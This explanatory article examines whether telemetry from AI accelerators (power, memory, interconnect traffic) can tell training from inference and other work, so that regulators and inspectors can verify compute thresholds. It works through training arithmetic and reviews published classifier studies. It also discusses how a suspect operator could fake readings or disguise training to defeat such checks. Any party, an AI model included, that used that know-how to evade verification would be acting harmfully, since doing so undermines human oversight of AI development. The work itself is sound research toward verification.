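# Classifying AI workloads from accelerator power, memory and interconnect telemetry

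## The question, the signals and how classifiers are scored

Someone outside a data centre, such as a regulator or treaty inspector, may want to know whether its chips are training a large AI model, rather than answering questions with an existing one or simulating the weather. They may not want to rely on the owner's word, and the owner will not want to hand over code and data full of trade secrets and customers' private information. Workload classification is an attempt to avoid both by inferring the kind of computation from telemetry, which consists of measurements of a machine's operation, such as power, memory use and network traffic, that do not include the data the machine processes.

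Accelerators are chips built for the matrix arithmetic used in AI. The best known are NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). Training is any computation that changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs the model without changing its parameters.

### Rules that depend on the answer

Legislators in Europe and the United States identify the most powerful models partly by how much arithmetic went into training them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The European threshold, the lower of the two, is 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that in total has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties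 under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in the text as of 27 July, but it may change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon cross the threshold, which dates from 2023, and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated, though the Commission had not committed to doing so.

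In the United States, the compute thresholds in force are set by state law. California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. It took effect in January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's law uses the same figure but takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* guide. A federal executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP until its repeal in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Several bipartisan bills in Congress would introduce mandatory duties, but none has become law, according to Tam's *United States*.

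Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Governing Through the Cloud* that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 NVIDIA H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. One H100 at that rate would need nearly 15,000 years. The European threshold is a tenth as high, so the same chips would reach it in nine days.

Enforcement relies heavily on what developers report about themselves. Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers serve as an independent check, much as banks keep records and verify identities under anti-money-laundering rules. A provider could estimate what kind of work a customer is running and how much computation it has used, without looking at code or data. The amount of computation alone sets an upper limit on what any single training run could have used. But the provider has to classify the work to tell whether a customer who rents 60,000 chips for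 three months is running one giant training job, hundreds of small ones, or a popular chatbot.

Heim and colleagues outline a procedure in which the provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that are big enough for a frontier model and collects labelled measurements on them. The provider asks any customer who wants one of these configurations to declare the intended use, runs a classifier to check the declaration, and investigates further where the classifier is unsure. Six commercial providers told the researchers in interviews that they often collect such measurements already, to optimize their services. The researchers warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They also note that the check is much less effective when an AI developer owns its data centres, because the provider and the customer are then the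 same company.

Some proposed international agreements would rely even more on distinguishing training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari point to a proposal by Scher and colleagues (2025) under which states would monitor training above certain compute thresholds, and restrict or prohibit it, while inference stayed legal, even though both use the same hardware. Misclassifying a workload under such a rule could lead one government to falsely accuse another, or let a prohibited training run go unnoticed.

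In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list reliable workload classification as an open problem and ask whether processor measurements could sort computation into training, inference and work unrelated to AI. A usable method would have to protect customers' privacy, withstand customers' attempts to disguise their workloads, and cope with changes in hardware, software and algorithms.

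### Training, inference and everything else

Training repeats the same step, many thousands of times in a large run. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the model's layers and compare the output with the right answer. In the backward pass, they go through the layers in reverse and calculate the gradients, which measure how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The optimizer update then uses the gradients to change the parameters. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two extra numbers per parameter in memory between steps. Inference doesn't need this optimizer state.

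When many chips share a batch, each one computes gradients only for its own portion. Before the update, they perform an all-reduce, a collective operation that sums the values held on all the chips and gives every chip the result. A training cluster therefore tends to repeat a cycle of heavy arithmetic, a burst of communication and an update.

Inference consists of forward passes alone. In a language model it has two phases. Prefill processes the user's prompt in parallel, so the chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory for many tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and the arithmetic units stay busy. Decode generates the reply one token at a time. The chip has to fetch the parameters again for every new token and does little computation with them, so memory speed is usually the limit. Operators reduce this problem by decoding for many users together. Inference therefore covers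 a wide range of physical behaviour, and a chip that is mostly doing prefill can look much like one in training.

The third class is everything else. The most important member here is scientific computing, which includes simulations of fluids, molecules or stars, and common mathematical operations like the Fourier transform. Many simulations repeat the same calculation over a grid at each time step, so a regular rhythm alone does not prove that a chip is training an AI model. Heim and colleagues suggest numerical precision as one way to tell AI work from scientific computing, since AI work commonly uses lower-precision numbers than most scientific codes. Rahman and Tajdari also put graphics rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips in this class.

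The three classes do not exactly match the stages of making a model. Heim and colleagues divide a model's life into design, training, enhancement and deployment. They put fine-tuning under enhancement, but it changes parameters, so a three-class classifier should call it training. Reinforcement learning includes both inference, when the model generates many attempts, and training, when it learns from them. An hour of it therefore has no single correct label, though New York's law counts reinforcement learning towards the total.

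### The parts of a cluster and how to measure them

Each of these activities leaves traces in particular hardware. The chip does the arithmetic in thousands of small cores. High-bandwidth memory in the same package holds the parameters and, during training, the gradients and optimizer state. A server (or node) typically contains eight such chips, with fast links between them and a slower connection to an ordinary processor that assigns their work. A network of cables and switches joins the servers into a cluster. Heavy arithmetic mainly raises power draw. An all-reduce produces traffic on the links within a server if the chips are in the same server, and on the network if they are not.

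An observer can tap into this at several points.

| Channel | What it reads | How often | Who controls the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) | One chip's power, temperature, clock speeds, memory in use, utilization, and traffic to the host processor | Once a second in the experiments of Rahman and Tajdari | Whoever runs the server's software |
| Performance counters | Events inside one chip, such as instructions executed or memory transactions | For every small program on the chip under a full profiler; at intervals under lighter tools | Whoever runs the server's software, using the chip maker's tools |
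| External current probe | Electric current into one chip's board | As fast as the instrument allows, often thousands of times a second | Whoever owns the probe, possibly an outside verifier |
| Switch flow records | Who sent how many bytes to whom, and when, without the content | Per connection or per interval, usually seconds to minutes | Whoever runs the network |
| Building meter | Power of a whole building or a section of it | From several times a second to once per billing interval | The electricity company or the building's owner |

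NVML is a software interface that comes with NVIDIA's GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari report that polling nine of its readings does not measurably slow down the work. Performance counters, which are hardware registers that count events inside the chip, give far more detail, but the overhead depends on the tool used to read them. Rahman and Tajdari cite one study in which reading counters through NVIDIA's kernel profiler added 1,200% to 5,300% overhead, which means a job would take 13 to 54 times as long. That may be fine for an occasional inspection, but operators would not accept it for continuous monitoring.

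The last column of the table matters at least as much as the others. A cloud provider that wants to know what a tenant is running can generally trust its own readings, because it controls the machine underneath the tenant's software. Even a tenant who rents a bare server with no provider software on it still has to use the provider's network. But if the data centre's operator is under suspicion, NVML readings pass through software that the suspect controls. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the hardware prevents the operator from switching off, altering or faking the readings, and their results hold for an operator only if it does.

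*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* takes a more pessimistic starting point.

 

The 2026 paper assumes that GPUs expose little telemetry an outsider can trust, and that a well-resourced adversary can modify or virtualize the chips. It therefore looks for timing and memory measurements that need neither trusted firmware nor the vendor's counters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) instead measures from outside the chip. The verifier owns a current probe on the auxiliary power supply of a single GPU, while the operator keeps full control of the GPU. The operator cannot edit the probe's readings in software, but someone must be allowed in to install the probe, and it measures only current.

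### Scoring a classifier

A classifier takes a window of telemetry, usually 5 to 60 seconds long, and gives it one label. To test it, researchers run workloads of known class and count the right and wrong labels in a confusion matrix. Here is one for 1,000 invented windows.

| True class | Labelled training | Labelled inference | Labelled other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90 | 8 | 2 | 100 |
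| Inference | 28 | 665 | 7 | 700 |
| Other | 8 | 12 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 126 | 685 | 189 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all windows labeled correctly, here (90 + 665 + 180) / 1,000, or 93.5%. If the labels are only "training" and "not training", confusing inference with other work no longer counts as an error, and the same classifier's accuracy rises to 95.4%. Published accuracies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same classes.

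Accuracy also hides whether a classifier catches training runs, which is what an inspector cares about. A classifier that called every window "inference" would be right 70% of the time here and would never catch one. Recall for training is the share of true training windows that are flagged as training. It would be zero for that classifier, and it is 90 out of 100, or 90%, for the one in our example. The false-positive rate is the share of other windows wrongly flagged as training, here 36 out of 900, or 4%. Precision is the share of flagged windows that really were training, here 90 out of 126, or 71%.

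The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. In the example it is 0.80 for training, 0.96 for inference and 0.93 for other work. Macro-averaged F1 is the average of the three, 0.89, with a rare class given as much weight as a common one. The lazy classifier would have a macro-averaged F1 of 0.27.

Precision depends on how common training is in the test data. Training made up 867 of the 1,404 runs that Rahman and Tajdari collected, about 62%. If windows were in that proportion, the invented classifier above, with 90% recall and a 4% false-positive rate, would have a precision of 97%. In a data centre where only one window in a hundred was training, the same classifier's precision would drop to about 19%, so about four out of five alarms would be false. A chip that never trains anything would set off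 about 115 false alarms a day, because the classifier would flag 4% of its 2,880 daily 30-second windows.

All of these scores also depend on which windows the researchers hold out for testing. The easy method is to pool the windows from every run and hold out a random fifth. This inflates the scores because windows from the same run are nearly identical. They come from the same model on the same chip, with the same settings and often at nearly the same temperature. An hour-long run gives 120 windows of 30 seconds, and under a random split, both neighbours of a test window are also in the test set only about 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). In the other 96% of cases, the classifier has trained on at least one adjacent window.

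A classifier tested on windows from the same jobs it learned from can score well by recognizing the job. Suppose one training job occupies exactly 31.4 gigabytes of memory from start to finish. The classifier may learn the rule "31.4 gigabytes means training", which labels all of that job's remaining windows correctly but doesn't help it classify other jobs.

A held-out test removes the shortcut by keeping whole groups out of the training data. The easiest version holds out entire runs, though the same model and chip may still appear in other runs. Holding out every run of a given model, chip type or workload is harder and closer to the inspector's problem, because no one will have training data from a developer's next frontier model. Even then, the result applies only to the kind of novelty tested, so a classifier that copes with an unfamiliar chip may still fail on an unfamiliar model.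 Heim and colleagues add that researchers mostly produce labelled data by running the workloads themselves, on a few hardware configurations, with more uniform software and datasets than real customers would use.

A classifier can be much less accurate on chips that were not in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly identified every new run of undisguised work when its training data included runs from the chip being tested. When it was trained on a single consumer graphics card and tested on data-centre chips, its accuracy often fell below 50%, though it stayed above 90% when the classifier was trained on one data-centre chip and tested on another.

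## What the arithmetic of training predicts

A classifier should only be expected to work on an unfamiliar model if it relies on something that training involves regardless of the model or chip. The arithmetic of a training step suggests several candidates. As an example, suppose a language model has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192 (the number of values that represent each token between layers).

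### Operations per token

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying activations, the intermediate numbers that represent the text inside the model, by matrices of parameters. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token.

The backward pass needs two matrix products for every one in the forward pass. One gives the gradients for the layer's parameters, and the other gives the gradients for its inputs, which the preceding layer needs to compute its own gradients. Each takes another 2N operations, so the backward pass takes about 4N and training takes about 6N in total. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses this estimate, and *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, derives it matrix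 by matrix. The example model needs about 140 billion operations per token to run and 420 billion to train.

The 6N rule leaves out part of the attention mechanism, which compares each token with the earlier ones and so takes more work as the text gets longer. *CWM* (2025) puts the extra operations at 6 × context length × hidden size × number of layers for each training token. With a context of 8,192 tokens, that adds about 32 billion operations in the example, or 8%. Developers also often discard most activations and recompute them for the backward pass, because storing them all takes a lot of memory. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) puts the extra computation at 33%, equal to one more forward pass, which raises the total to 8N. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N in these formulas counts only those, though memory still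 has to hold all the parameters.

Training therefore takes three or four times as much arithmetic per token as inference. But a training chip may process fewer tokens per second, so it doesn't necessarily do three times as much arithmetic per second.

### Memory: 16 bytes per parameter against two

Large models usually train in mixed precision. The chips do most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, but keep 32-bit copies for the optimizer update, which can make changes too small to register in 16 bits. Rajbhandari and colleagues count 16 bytes of memory per parameter when training with Adam.

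| What training keeps in memory | Bytes per parameter | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Parameters, 32-bit copy | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's running average of the gradients | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradients | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Inference requires only the first row plus a key-value cache. The cache stores two sets of intermediate results, keys and values, for every token so far in a conversation, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text to generate each new token. Its size in bytes is 2 × bytes per number × size of each attention head × number of key-value heads × layers × tokens. If the example model has eight key-value heads of size 128, the cache for an 8,192-token conversation takes up 2.7 GB.

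On paper, then, training has a memory footprint eight times as large. I wouldn't expect an inspector to see anything so clear. — 

The 16-byte figure is a convention. *BAdam* (2024) keeps the gradients in 32 bits and gives 18 bytes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives about 8 bytes, or 560 GB for a model of this size, which would require storing everything in 16 bits. Developers also have good commercial reasons to reduce the optimizer state. According to *Gefen* (2026), Adam's two averages add roughly twice the memory of the parameters, and newer optimizers save space by, for example, sharing one average among many parameters.

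Inference can use far more than two bytes per parameter. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* uses the example of Llama 2-13B, an older model with a large cache. Its parameters take up 26 GB, and each 8,192-token conversation adds 6.7 GB of cache, so four conversations take up more memory than the model itself. Serving more conversations at once produces more tokens per chip, so operators have a reason to fill the remaining memory. In the 70-billion-parameter example, about 365 long conversations would bring total memory use to the same 1,120 GB as training.

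The eightfold difference is also a property of the whole model, but telemetry comes from single chips. Each chip holds 17.5 GB whether a developer spreads the training state over 64 chips or an operator spreads the parameters over eight for inference. Activations add to this in training and the cache adds to it in inference, both by an amount that depends on how much text the chips process at once.

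### Traffic between chips

An all-reduce usually works by passing data around a ring. Each of k chips divides its gradients into k pieces. In the first half, called a reduce-scatter, the chips pass pieces to their neighbours and add them up until each chip holds the finished sum of one piece. In the second half, called an all-gather, the chips pass the finished sums around the ring until every chip has all of them. Each half takes k − 1 rounds, and each chip sends 1/k of the data in each round. Every chip therefore sends 2(k − 1)/k times the size of the gradients, which is close to twice their size when k is large.

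Suppose each copy of the 70-billion-parameter model occupies 64 chips. The gradients take up 140 GB, so each chip holds 2.2 GB of them and exchanges these with the chips that hold the same part of the model in the other copies. Each chip sends 4.1 GB per training step with 16 copies (1,024 chips), rising to about 4.4 GB with many copies.

How often this happens depends on the batch size. If the 1,024 chips process four million tokens per step, each step takes 1.7 × 10^18 operations. An H200, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026). If all 1,024 chips are H200s running at 40% of that speed, a step lasts about four seconds. This is within the range of one to ten seconds that *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives for language-model training on H100s.

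Traffic is very different if the developer fully shards the model. Each chip then stores only a slice of the parameters, gradients and optimizer state, but runs the complete model on its own share of the batch. The chips must collect parameters from one another with an all-gather in the forward pass and another in the backward pass, then sum the gradients with a reduce-scatter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives the traffic for each operation as (k − 1)/k times the size of the data. The total is about three times 140 GB, or 420 GB per chip per step. That is 1.5 times what an all-reduce would send if every chip held a full copy, and nearly a hundred times the 4.4 GB above. The chips spread this traffic across the whole step as they work through the layers, so there may be no single burst at the end.

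Inference also produces a lot of traffic when the model is too big for one chip or too slow on one. The chips then usually work on every layer together and combine their partial results with two all-reduces per layer, as Rajbhandari and colleagues describe. In the example, each all-reduce handles 8,192 two-byte numbers per token. With the model split over eight chips, each chip sends 4.6 MB per token. A prompt of about 950 tokens therefore matches the 4.4 GB of gradient traffic from a whole training step, and an 8,192-token prompt produces 38 GB.

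Training that splits its layers in this way has the same kind of activation traffic, with six all-reduces per layer if it recomputes activations. If each copy in the example consists of eight servers with ten layers on each, every chip sends about 430 GB of activations per step over the links inside its server. The gradient exchange doesn't use those links, because the chips that hold the same part of the model in other copies are in other servers. The gradients have to cross the network between servers, while the activation sums stay inside each server, so that network is a better place to look for the gradient exchange. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMPrism* that training steps on a production platform end with a burst of gradient traffic on that network.

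Scher and Thiergart (2024) rely on this difference in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, where they suggest giving groups of, for example, 128 chips fast connections to each other but very slow connections to the outside, "enough for inference tokens but not training gradients". A group of that size holds two copies of the example model, and would have to send out about 245 GB per four-second step to take part in the 1,024-chip run. If it were generating 100,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes each, it would send out less than half a megabyte per second. However, they list advances in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification, since developers keep finding ways to train with less communication. They are less hopeful about classifying chips by power consumption, which they think would probably be difficult if the suspect were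 a state.

### Why the optimizer update is quiet

For each parameter it updates, Adam reads four numbers from memory: the parameter, its gradient and the two running averages. It then does some simple arithmetic and writes back the new parameter and averages. *NOVAK* (2026) describes an efficient version that does this in a single pass. At four bytes per number, four reads and three writes come to 28 bytes. The mixed-precision recipe in the table above gives the same total, because the gradient is two bytes smaller but the chip also writes a two-byte copy of the new parameter.

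For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Adam update moves 224 GB. An H200 can move 4.8 TB per second, so the update takes at least 47 milliseconds. Adam needs about 15 operations per parameter, or about half an operation per byte, while an H200 can do around 200 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. The arithmetic units are therefore idle for nearly all of the update while data moves, which is why *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* predicts that the update will be quieter than the forward and backward passes.

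The 47 milliseconds are a lower limit for this recipe, and real update times vary widely. Keeping everything in 16 bits reduces the data to move. *FORGE* (2026) counts 16 bytes per parameter for this, including the initial write of the gradient, and 12 for its own method. Inefficient software makes updates slower. *Chronicals* (2026) reports that a standard update of a model with 494 million parameters runs thousands of small programs and takes 30 to 120 milliseconds, although an A100 (an older NVIDIA chip) could move 28 bytes per parameter in about 7 milliseconds.

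The update also stands out less when more chips share it. At 40% of peak speed, one H200 should take about half a second to run the forward and backward passes of an 8-billion-parameter model on eight 512-token texts, the batch size that *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* used for most of its models. A 47-millisecond update would then be nearly a tenth of the step. In the 1,024-chip run, each chip updates only 1.1 billion parameters, which takes about 6 milliseconds of a four-second step, or less than 0.2%. Dividing the optimizer state among the 16 copies as well would reduce that to 0.4 milliseconds. The update is therefore a promising signal in single-chip experiments, but much less so in the very large runs that regulators care about most.

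### Workloads that break the predictions

Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs per byte moved to or from memory, should separate training from at least some inference. Each 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes and is used in two operations per token, so the intensity of a matrix multiplication is roughly the number of tokens the chip processes together. In the roofline model, a standard way to estimate performance, a chip runs at full speed only if the intensity exceeds the ratio of its peak arithmetic speed to its memory bandwidth. That ratio is about 206 for an H200, and How To Scale Your Model gives 240 for Google's TPU v5e.

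Decode for a single user has an arithmetic intensity of about one operation per byte. An operator would need more than 200 simultaneous conversations to bring the main matrix multiplications up to full speed, and their caches often take up too much memory for that. Even then, attention would remain slow, because every conversation has its own cache to read. Training has thousands of tokens in a batch, so its intensity is far higher, and the two should be easy to tell apart.

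Prefill is hard to distinguish from training because prompts are often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, which gives it the same high arithmetic intensity. To test the extent of the overlap, Rahman and Tajdari measured 286 non-training configurations on an H100 NVL. These included image classifiers of various sizes, prefill and decode with versions of GPT-2, models with lower-precision numbers, and a training program with the backward pass and update removed. Of the 286 configurations, 101 (35%) fell within the range of arithmetic intensity they had measured for training. Prefill with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly. Some image classifiers entered the range with a single image, and others did so once the batch was large enough. Decode stayed limited by memory.

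Rahman and Tajdari deliberately picked corner cases, their language models were tiny by current standards, and their training reference used 32-bit numbers, while large models mostly train in 16 bits or fewer. The 35% therefore doesn't estimate how often real inference would be mistaken for training. But prefill is so common that its overlap with training is enough to rule out a simple threshold on arithmetic intensity.

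Low-rank fine-tuning is hard to classify because it is training that lacks several of the expected signs. The developer freezes the original parameters and trains small additional matrices. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 40 million added parameters, the frozen parameters take up 16 GB and the trainable part, including its optimizer state, takes up 0.6 GB. Full training would need 128 GB. The optimizer update could take as little as a quarter of a millisecond. The backward pass also needs less computation. It still has to carry gradients back through every layer, but it can skip the gradients of the frozen parameters, so the total for both passes falls from about 6N to about 4N operations per token. The main remaining sign of training is a backward pass about as long as the forward pass. This difficulty matters more for rules that also count fine-tuning than for detecting new frontier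 models, which nobody trains from scratch this way.

Many scientific simulations use an all-reduce at every time step, for instance to add up the total energy or the remaining error across all chips, so an all-reduce alone does not indicate training. The amount of data can help distinguish the two, because a simulation's all-reduce may sum only a few numbers, while training has to combine one gradient for every trainable parameter. An observer who can see only that the chips pause regularly to communicate could not tell them apart.

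### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari consider energy use the hardest signal for a developer to hide. Training takes three times the arithmetic of inference for the same number of tokens. They argue that it must therefore take three times the energy, and that a developer can avoid this only by training less. They suggest that classifiers may come to rely more on energy as evaders learn to defeat other signals.

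Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as prefill, but a power meter measures energy per second, not per token. At 40% of its peak speed, an H200 could process about 940 tokens per second when training the 70-billion-parameter model as one of many chips, or about 2,800 tokens per second in prefill. It would do the same amount of arithmetic per second either way, so it should draw roughly similar power. An observer who sees an hour of high power cannot tell whether the chip trained on 3.4 million tokens or processed 10 million tokens of prompts.

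Decoding a token can even take more energy than training on one. To generate one token for a single user, an H200 has to read all 140 GB of parameters, which takes 29 milliseconds. Training on one token takes about one millisecond of chip time. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives an idle power of around 100 watts for an H100, against a rated maximum of 700. If an H200 is similar, the decoded token would take about four times as much energy as the training token, even if the chip drew only idle power while decoding. Decoding for many users together brings the energy per token down again, because each read of the parameters then produces a token for every user.

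Rahman and Tajdari also cite measurements from Microsoft's cloud in which inference drew less power than training. These are useful evidence about power draw, but not about the ratio of operations per token. Decode leaves much of the chip's arithmetic hardware idle, so it would tend to draw less power than training whatever the ratio.

Energy measurements could still help a verifier who had a trustworthy token count from another source, such as billing records. If a cluster used far more energy than its declared inference could account for, the excess would need another explanation. The verifier would also need to know how many of the tokens came from prompts and how many conversations the chips decoded at once, because energy per token depends heavily on both.

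### Level and rhythm

Memory in use, average power, arithmetic intensity and total traffic are all levels, meaning how high a reading is over a window. Levels depend on the type of chip and on choices that have little to do with whether a model is learning, such as the number of chips, the batch size and the length of the prompts. They can still rule out some workloads. For example, a chip decoding for a few users has an arithmetic intensity far too low for ordinary large-scale training. Rahman and Tajdari use levels to separate AI from other work, but the second stage of their classifier, which separates training from inference, ignores absolute levels of memory, power and clock speed and relies on how the readings vary over time.

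Training has a different rhythm from inference: it alternates forward and backward passes, exchanges gradients and updates the optimizer. These differences are more fundamental to training, because each step has to compute gradients and apply them before the next can begin. Ordinary inference doesn't need a periodic exchange whose size depends on the number of trainable parameters and not on how much text the chips process. Rahman and Tajdari write that their classifier learned to recognize the all-gathers and reduce-scatters of fully sharded training. But none of their nine readings covers the direct links between chips, so the classifier can only have detected these exchanges indirectly, perhaps from changes in power or utilization.

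Telemetry sampled once per second can only resolve cycles longer than two seconds. That is enough for the four-second step of the 1,024-chip run, but too slow for the half-second step on a single H200, and far too slow to catch a 47-millisecond update reliably. Decode is also cyclic, but when eight H200s share the model, it starts a new step every few milliseconds, so at one reading per second it would appear as a steady level.

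## Job records from working computing centres

Computing centres collected telemetry for years before anyone proposed using it to enforce rules on AI. Their operators wanted to find wasted capacity, predict failures, plan purchases and catch users who mined cryptocurrency on public machines. Most researchers who built classifiers from such records therefore tried to tell which of a set of known programs a machine was running, rather than whether an unknown program was training a model. Heim and colleagues nonetheless cite some of the resulting accuracies when they argue that cloud providers could recognize training.

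### Naming the neural network

The MIT Supercloud is a research cluster with 224 GPU servers, each with two 32 GB NVIDIA V100 chips. In *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) released records of more than a million jobs from it. They sampled every GPU assigned to a job every 100 milliseconds, while the older public datasets they reviewed sampled GPUs at most once a minute. Their stated aims mostly concerned running a cluster well, but they also hoped the data would help detect policy violations.

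*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes 3,430 labelled jobs, about 0.3% of the full dataset. The researchers ran these jobs themselves to get the labelled examples a classifier needs. The jobs cover ten families of neural network, divided into 26 classes. Nine variants of U-Net, a network that outlines objects in images, account for 1,431 jobs. Most of the others use image classifiers (VGG, ResNet and Inception), and the rest use two language models (BERT and its smaller version DistilBERT) and four networks that work on graphs.

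All 3,430 labelled jobs in the challenge are training jobs, and the task is to identify which of 26 networks a GPU is training. The labelled set therefore can't test whether a program can tell training from inference, which is what an inspector wants to know, because a program that always answered "training" would be right every time. Samsi and colleagues had planned to add jobs that ran both training and inference on language models, but the labelled set contains no inference.

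The input is a table of 540 readings from each of seven sensors, covering about a minute. The sensors report GPU utilization, memory utilization, free memory, used memory, chip temperature, memory temperature and power draw. Tang and colleagues took the minute from the start of the job, the middle, or a random point, and drew five different random samples. They put 80% of the series in the training set and tested on the rest. These were some of their baseline accuracies:

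| Method | First minute | Middle minute | Random minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on compressed readings | 82.1% | 80.8% | 75.3–76.8% |
| Random forest on compressed readings | 83.2% | 89.8% | 85.6–86.7% |
| Random forest on 28 summary numbers | 81.8% | 93.0% | 90.0–90.9% |
| Recurrent neural network (LSTM) | 82.6% | 92.1% | 90.8% |

These scores are high for 26 classes, since the most common network, Inception4, accounts for only about 7% of the jobs. Most of the methods classify jobs less accurately from the first minute of data. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because jobs spend that minute loading and preparing data, which looks much the same for every network.

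The best result came from a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It used only 28 numbers per sample, describing how strongly each sensor varied and how each pair of sensors moved together. In a related model, the variances of GPU utilization and power draw were among the three most useful numbers. The 28 numbers reflect both the level of the readings and their fluctuations during training, because the formula doesn't subtract each sample's own average before multiplying the readings together. A job that holds steadily at an unusually high power therefore also gets a large "variance". The published scores don't show how much level and fluctuation each contributed.

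The figure that Heim and colleagues quote comes from a follow-up, *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, in which Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) used the same seven sensors but summarized the whole job instead of one minute of it. They cut each series into 100 or 1,000 windows, took the mean or standard deviation of every window, and trained three standard classifiers on the results. The best exceeded 95% accuracy. They report a gain of five percentage points over a 90% baseline that they ran themselves, but the gain is only about two points over the 93.0% that Tang and colleagues had published.

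Summarizing a whole job requires waiting until it ends. That is fine for a computing centre reviewing last month's jobs, but an inspector watching a three-month training run would want an answer earlier. Weiss and colleagues suggest early classification as future research.

### One job on both sides of the split

Weiss and colleagues obtained 19,481 GPU series from the 3,430 jobs, nearly six per job, because many jobs used several GPUs. They split the series into training and test sets with a standard tool that keeps class proportions the same in both sets. The tool doesn't keep series from the same job together, and they mention no other step to do so.

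GPUs that share a training job usually run the same network in step on different portions of the batch, so their power, memory and utilization should look very similar. If the series are split 80/20 at random, a test series from a two-GPU job has an 80% chance that the other GPU's series is in the training set. For an eight-GPU job, at least one of the other seven series is almost certain to be there. The classifier can then score well by recognizing a job it has already seen. Tang and colleagues also count series rather than jobs and don't say whether their 80/20 split kept each job's series together, so their scores may have the same problem.

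How much this inflated the accuracies is unknown. Single-GPU jobs have no matching records from other GPUs, and some networks probably differ enough for a classifier to recognize them in a new job. A test that held out whole jobs would measure the inflation, and it would be easy to run because the data are public.

A stricter test using a network that was not in the training data makes no sense for this task. The classifier can output only one of 26 names, so it must misclassify any other network.

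### Recognizing scientific programs from power alone

In scientific computing, researchers have tried using much less information. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, used a single sensor on the power supply of an entire rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They wanted to help administrators notice when users ran work other than what they had applied to do. Their example was a 2014 case in which researchers mined cryptocurrency on a machine funded by the US National Science Foundation.

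The rack held 36 servers with ordinary processors and no GPUs. Copos and Peisert ran benchmarks that imitate scientific codes, such as fluid dynamics and particle transport, and recorded each benchmark 50 times with the same input. The sensor logged current 120 times a second. Copos and Peisert cut the recordings into two-second windows, calculated features such as the strength of different frequencies, and gave groups of four consecutive windows to a random forest.

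When the rack ran one program at a time, the classifier recognized three of the ten programs perfectly and three more with F1 scores of 0.89 or above. But it identified only 3% of the windows from CG, a solver for systems of equations. It also mislabelled so many other programs as IS, an integer-sorting program, that only 17% of its IS labels were right. The average of the ten published F1 scores is 0.73, well below the "precision up to 97% and recall of 95%" in the abstract.

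Racks often run several jobs at once. To imitate this, Copos and Peisert added recordings of other programs to the one they wanted to recognize. Average accuracy fell as they added more, and precision fell more than recall, which means more false alarms. Accuracy fell least for programs that drew a lot of current. One of them, MINIFE, kept precision and recall of about 93% with ten other programs added. This is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for large training runs, which draw a lot of power and tend to fill whole racks.

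Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues tried the same idea a year later in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, using a single IBM server and power meters at the wall socket that took 200 readings a second. They hoped to help a scheduler place jobs where they would use energy most efficiently. The server had accelerator cards, but the experiments used only its two CPUs. With six benchmarks running as parallel threads, the macro-averaged F1 was 98%. The researchers tested on complete, unseen runs, so neighbouring windows could not inflate that score, but the programs and their settings were the same as in training.

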